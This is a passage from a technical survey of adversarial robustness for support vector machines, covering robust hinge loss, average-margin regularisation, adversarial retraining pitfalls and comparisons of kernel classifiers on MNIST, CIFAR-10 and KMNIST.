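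The last two rows show that preprocessing can undo the benefit. Whitening rotates the data into uncorrelated directions and rescales each to the same variance. Tanay and Griffin chose C for the best performance after each kind of preprocessing, and test error was only 1.2% with standardised pixels and 1.5% with whitening. But after rescaling, a large weight on a nearly constant pixel adds little to the penalty. With whitening, perturbations on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to change the class, and the classifier was fragile even to random changes.

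One remedy is to penalise the weights in pixel units. If v_f is the weight on a standardised pixel with standard deviation σ_f, this means penalising Σ (v_f/σ_f)² instead of Σ v_f². Tanay and Griffin also mention setting a minimum variance before rescaling.

### Rewarding the average distance

Regularisation turns w toward the class averages only as a side effect of shrinking it. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, instead add a linear term to the training objective that favours a larger average margin. For a linear SVM, one can write the new objective as

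½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)) − (λ/n) Σᵢ yᵢ g(xᵢ),

where n is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength of the reward. With equally common classes the offset cancels from the last term, and the solution is

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ + (λ/2)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The sum over support vectors has the same form as in an ordinary SVM, although its coefficients may differ. The added term pulls w toward the line between the class averages.

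In the earlier example with nine ordinary points and one unusual point per class, the hard-margin SVM put every point at a Euclidean distance of 1.2 from the boundary. Setting λ to 1.2 makes w exactly parallel to the line between the class averages. The ordinary points are then 2.0 from the boundary and the unusual ones 0.48. The median distance rises by two thirds, but accuracy starts to fall at a much smaller budget.

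The reward in average-margin training has no upper limit, unlike Wu and Yu's capped reward, so a few remote examples can strongly influence w. Wu and Yu's results showed that a test of average-margin training also needs a control with the same regularisation but no reward.

### The robust hinge loss

Neither method uses the attacker's budget. To include it, one can replace each signed score in the hinge loss with the lowest score the attacker can reach, y g(x) − ε‖w‖₁ for a maximum-norm budget without a box. The hinge loss never falls as the signed score falls, so its largest value within the budget is

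max(0, 1 − y g(x) + ε‖w‖₁).

The robust hinge loss is zero only if the signed score stays at 1 or above under the strongest attack. The loss is convex in w and b, so training remains a convex problem, and it needs no simulated attacks. When pixels are limited to the range 0 to 1, D(ε), the largest fall in the signed score that this range allows, replaces ε‖w‖₁, and the problem is still convex.

Setting the derivatives to zero shows what the loss does to each weight. Let h_f be half the difference between the two classes' average values of feature f, taken over the examples that still have a positive loss. (Examples exactly at the corner of the loss count in part.) Then w_f is proportional to

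sign(h_f) max(0, |h_f| − ε).

Training thus gives zero weight to every pixel whose average evidence is no larger than the budget ε, and it subtracts ε from the average evidence of the rest. An attacker could completely cancel the evidence in the discarded pixels, so under attack they do more harm than good. They may still help on clean images, which is why discarding them lowers clean accuracy.

The same formula limits the training budget ε. If the classes are equally common and ε is at least half the largest per-pixel difference between their average images, w = 0 minimises the objective and training returns no classifier.

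### A budget for each example or one for all

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a result that is easy to confuse with the robust hinge loss. Their attacker has a single total budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the data, the worst total loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ)) + c × (dual norm of w).

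The dual norm of w is now outside the hinge loss. Each unit of budget can raise the loss of any one example by at most this norm, and by exactly that much if the example's loss is already positive. Non-separable data always contain such an example, so the attacker can use the whole budget on it.

Suppose the five points with signed scores of 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.6 were training examples. Their ordinary hinge losses add up to 1.2. An attacker with a maximum-norm budget of 0.01 for each example raises the total to 1.57. The two points with the highest scores stay above 1, so they add no loss. An attacker who can divide a total budget of 0.05 among the examples raises the loss to 1.98 by using it all on one point.

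The theorem lets us interpret ordinary regularisation as a form of robustness, since penalties on ‖w‖₂ and on its square produce the same set of classifiers as their strengths vary. But an evasion attacker can use the full budget on every input. Adding nε‖w‖₁ outside the hinge loss, where n is the number of training examples, gives only an upper bound on the total loss under that attack. This penalty also keeps shrinking the weights after every example is safe, whereas the term inside the robust hinge loss affects only examples that are not yet safe.

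With either kind of budget, the norm has to match the attack:

| Attacker's limit | Norm of w to penalise | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | ‖w‖₁ | concentrates them on features with strong evidence |
| Euclidean length of the change | ‖w‖₂ | shrinks them all in proportion |
| Sum of the absolute changes | largest absolute weight | spreads them over many features |

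A sparse SVM trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may be a poor choice for the malware detector in the 2013 experiments, because the attacker there concentrated on the most influential keyword.

### Getting training to the robust solution

Feng and Paudice (2026) define the hard-margin version of this classifier, the maximum-norm-robust SVM, in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. It minimises ½‖w‖₂² subject to a signed score of at least 1 for every allowed perturbation of every training example. They study whether ordinary gradient descent finds this classifier when the hinge loss is replaced with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), assuming that some linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right.

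Under these conditions, training with attacks by gradient descent provably turns the weight vector w toward the robust SVM for any constant step size. Earlier work needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension. Training without attacks leads to the ordinary hard-margin SVM, so the two procedures produce different boundaries even after unlimited training.

Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the remaining difference in direction is at most a constant times ln(ln t)/ln t. This ratio is 0.28 after a thousand steps and still 0.15 after a billion. Feng and Paudice give an example with two training points for which no faster rate is possible. Stopping after a few thousand steps may therefore leave the classifier's direction far from that of the robust one.

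They also prove that no training time is long enough for every dataset. For any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a training example on which the loss is still above a fixed value after T steps, whatever the step size. The example has one large feature and 16T⁴ tiny ones. The weights on the tiny features keep jumping across zero, where the 1-norm has a kink, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large feature. The construction needs at least 19 million features, so it has little bearing on images with 784 pixels. It does show a weakness of plain gradient steps, which a quadratic-programming solver avoids for the robust hinge loss because it can set weights to exactly zero.

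### Why retraining on attacked copies can fail

A common shortcut is to attack a trained SVM, add the altered examples to the training set and train again. Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* that this helps little even on separable data.

It can even do damage, as a two-feature example shows. The positive class is the point (0.3, 0.1) and the negative class is the point (−0.3, −0.1). With ε = 0.2, the attack on the ordinary SVM moves the positive point to (0.1, −0.1) and the negative point to (−0.1, 0.1).

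| Training (hard margin) | Direction of w | Maximum-norm threshold of the original points |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | (3, 1) | 0.25 |
| Original points and attacked copies | (1, −1) | 0.10 |
| Robust SVM for ε = 0.2 | (1, 0) | 0.30 |

The retrained SVM classifies all four points correctly, so it passes any test that reuses the old attack. But a new attack succeeds with a budget of only 0.10, less than half the budget needed before retraining. Without a box constraint, the old attack moved every example of a class in the same direction, so retraining protected the SVM only against that direction. The robust hinge loss avoids this problem because it accounts for perturbations in every direction. Repeating the attack after each training step also avoids it.

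Simple examples like this one explain a mechanism but don't measure its size on real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) describes a linear classifier that could learn to separate two Gaussian classes however strongly an attacker corrupted its training data. Nonlinear classifiers on CIFAR-10 did not have this property.

### Measurements of adversarially trained linear SVMs

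Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, tested adversarially trained linear SVMs on six pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MNIST8M, an enlarged version of MNIST. They trained the SVMs with Zhou and colleagues' 2012 method. The FGSM and PGD attacks had a budget of 8/255 (0.031), and PGD took ten steps, each a quarter of that budget. They averaged the accuracies over ten trials.

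| Pair of classes | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 99.26% | 98.94% | 98.07% | 90.78% |
| MNIST, 8 and 9 | 98.69% | 96.23% | 94.04% | 80.09% |
| MNIST8M, 0 and 4 | 98.39% | 97.61% | 98.81% | 87.26% |
| MNIST8M, 6 and 8 | 98.94% | 98.53% | 97.16% | 90.87% |
| CIFAR-10, automobile and truck | 73.65% | 70.00% | 60.39% | 48.82% |
| CIFAR-10, dog and horse | 80.34% | 76.38% | 64.87% | 58.45% |

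These figures don't show how much adversarial training helped, because the paper has no ordinarily trained linear SVM for comparison. Its undefended model uses a Gaussian kernel.

The attacks are also suspect. FGSM is the strongest maximum-norm attack on a two-class linear SVM, yet PGD lowered accuracy on automobiles and trucks by almost ten points more than FGSM did. For zeros and fours, accuracy was higher under PGD than on clean images. The paper lists a separate running time for each attack, so the columns may come from separately trained models, but random variation between those models is too small to explain the gap of almost ten points. If the accuracies are right, the breakdown point for automobiles and trucks is above 0.031, about fifty times the estimate for the ten-class SVM on CIFAR-10. Some of that difference comes from having two classes instead of ten. An exact calculation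 from the weights would show how much of the difference is real.

Wu and colleagues included a proper control for SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by between 0.7 and 3.1 percentage points on the six class pairs and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.43 points. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it raised accuracy on eights and nines from 83.36% to 89.41%.

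Their method puts ε′‖w‖₂ inside the hinge loss, where w is now the weight vector in the kernel's own feature space. For a kernel that depends only on distance, k(x, z) = f(‖x − z‖₂), a lemma by Xu and colleagues gives

ε′ = √(2f(0) − 2f(ε)).

A ball of this radius in feature space covers every pixel perturbation of length ε, but it also contains points that no image maps to. Wu and colleagues consider the cover tight, whereas Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, say it is often over-conservative.

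Training the linear method on automobiles and trucks took about 11 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the kernel method. Wu and colleagues ran the linear method in a general-purpose convex solver, which probably explains most of the gap.

### Does a curved boundary help?

Researchers disagree about whether a kernel makes an SVM more robust. Yadav and colleagues report that a 2021 MIT thesis by T. T. Wang, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust. From their own experiments, they conclude that well-tuned kernel classifiers are more robust than neural networks trained without attacks.

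Part of the disagreement is about what "robust" means. Yadav and colleagues compared classifiers on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, at a maximum-norm budget of 40/255 (0.157):

| Classifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
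| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 16.2% |
| Ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel | 12.5% |

The Gaussian SVM may well be more robust than an ordinary network, but few people would call 16.2% accuracy robust. All three kernel classifiers use the same type of kernel, so the kernel alone can't explain the 73.4%, and the loss and tuning must matter too. Kernel logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost every other model.

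Yadav and colleagues tuned the length scale, which sets the width of the kernel's bumps, and the regularisation strength or learning rate. They selected the model with the best clean accuracy on validation images. Wu and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation and approximated the kernel with 1,024 random features. Yadav and colleagues found that such approximations are less robust when they use too few features, so Wu's undefended model may have been more fragile than a full Gaussian SVM.

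The choice of data also matters. The advantage of kernel classifiers was clearest on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, which all contain small greyscale images. Yadav and colleagues ran only limited tests on CIFAR-10, where kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks by up to 4 points on four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes. Their paper is inconsistent about LeNet, a small convolutional network. It describes kernel classifiers as consistently more robust than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere describes LeNet as more robust against maximum-norm attacks.

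For the main attacks, Yadav and colleagues ran PGD and a version of it with adaptive step sizes, both on the cross-entropy loss, and reported the lower accuracy. They also checked for misleading gradients with SPSA, an attack that needs only loss values. SPSA changes every pixel by a small amount α, up or down at random, then reverses all the changes, and estimates the gradient as

(L(x + αΔ) − L(x − αΔ)) / (2α) × Δ,

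where Δ is the random pattern of +1s and −1s. Averaging over many patterns makes the estimate less noisy. SPSA found errors that the gradient attacks had missed on one group of models, random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel, a more sharply peaked relative of the Gaussian. Yadav and colleagues found no such problem in the full kernel classifiers.

Checking with SPSA can't rule out stalling, because SPSA also stalls where the loss is flat. Stalling is a real risk at short length scales. The search for kernel logistic regression includes length scales of 2 and 1. A Gaussian kernel with length scale σ has γ = 1/(2σ²), so these correspond to γ = 0.125 and 0.5. Han and Rubinstein's attack on MNIST ones mostly failed at those values of γ, though the values are comparable only if the pixel scales match. Yadav and colleagues also found that shorter length scales increase measured robustness,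 which could mean either that the classifiers are more robust or that the attacks fail more often. Attacking each rival class separately would help distinguish these explanations.

None of the comparisons includes a linear SVM. The evidence for kernels mostly shows an advantage over ordinary neural networks, so it doesn't show how far the breakdown point would move if a kernel SVM replaced a linear SVM on the same images.

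### Choosing a method

The table applies when the tester chooses settings on validation images and measures results on separate test images. Because the thresholds for linear SVMs are exact, none of the comparisons depend on the attack.

| Choice | Expected gain | Cost in clean accuracy | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift b | useful if one class lies much closer to the boundary | usually small; errors move from one class to the other | median threshold of each class before and after |
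| Lower C, with the penalty in pixel units | larger Euclidean distances; the effect on maximum-norm budgets needs measuring | none, or even a gain, down to the most accurate C; rises below that | exact accuracy curve for each value of C |
| Reward the average distance | higher median distance if a few unusual images have tilted the boundary | more errors on unusual images | full accuracy curve, compared with the same regularisation and no reward |
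| Robust hinge loss with ε‖w‖₁ | targets the maximum-norm attacker directly; fails if ε is too large for the data | grows with ε as training discards weak pixels | exact accuracy curve, compared with an ordinary SVM at its own best C |
| Retrain once on attacked copies | unreliable and possibly negative | depends on the data | a new attack computed from the new weights |
| Gaussian or Laplacian kernel | disputed; unmeasured against a linear SVM in the experiments of Yadav and colleagues | varies with the loss; highest for kernel logistic regression | attacks on the score difference for each rival class, with several random starts and a gradient-free check |
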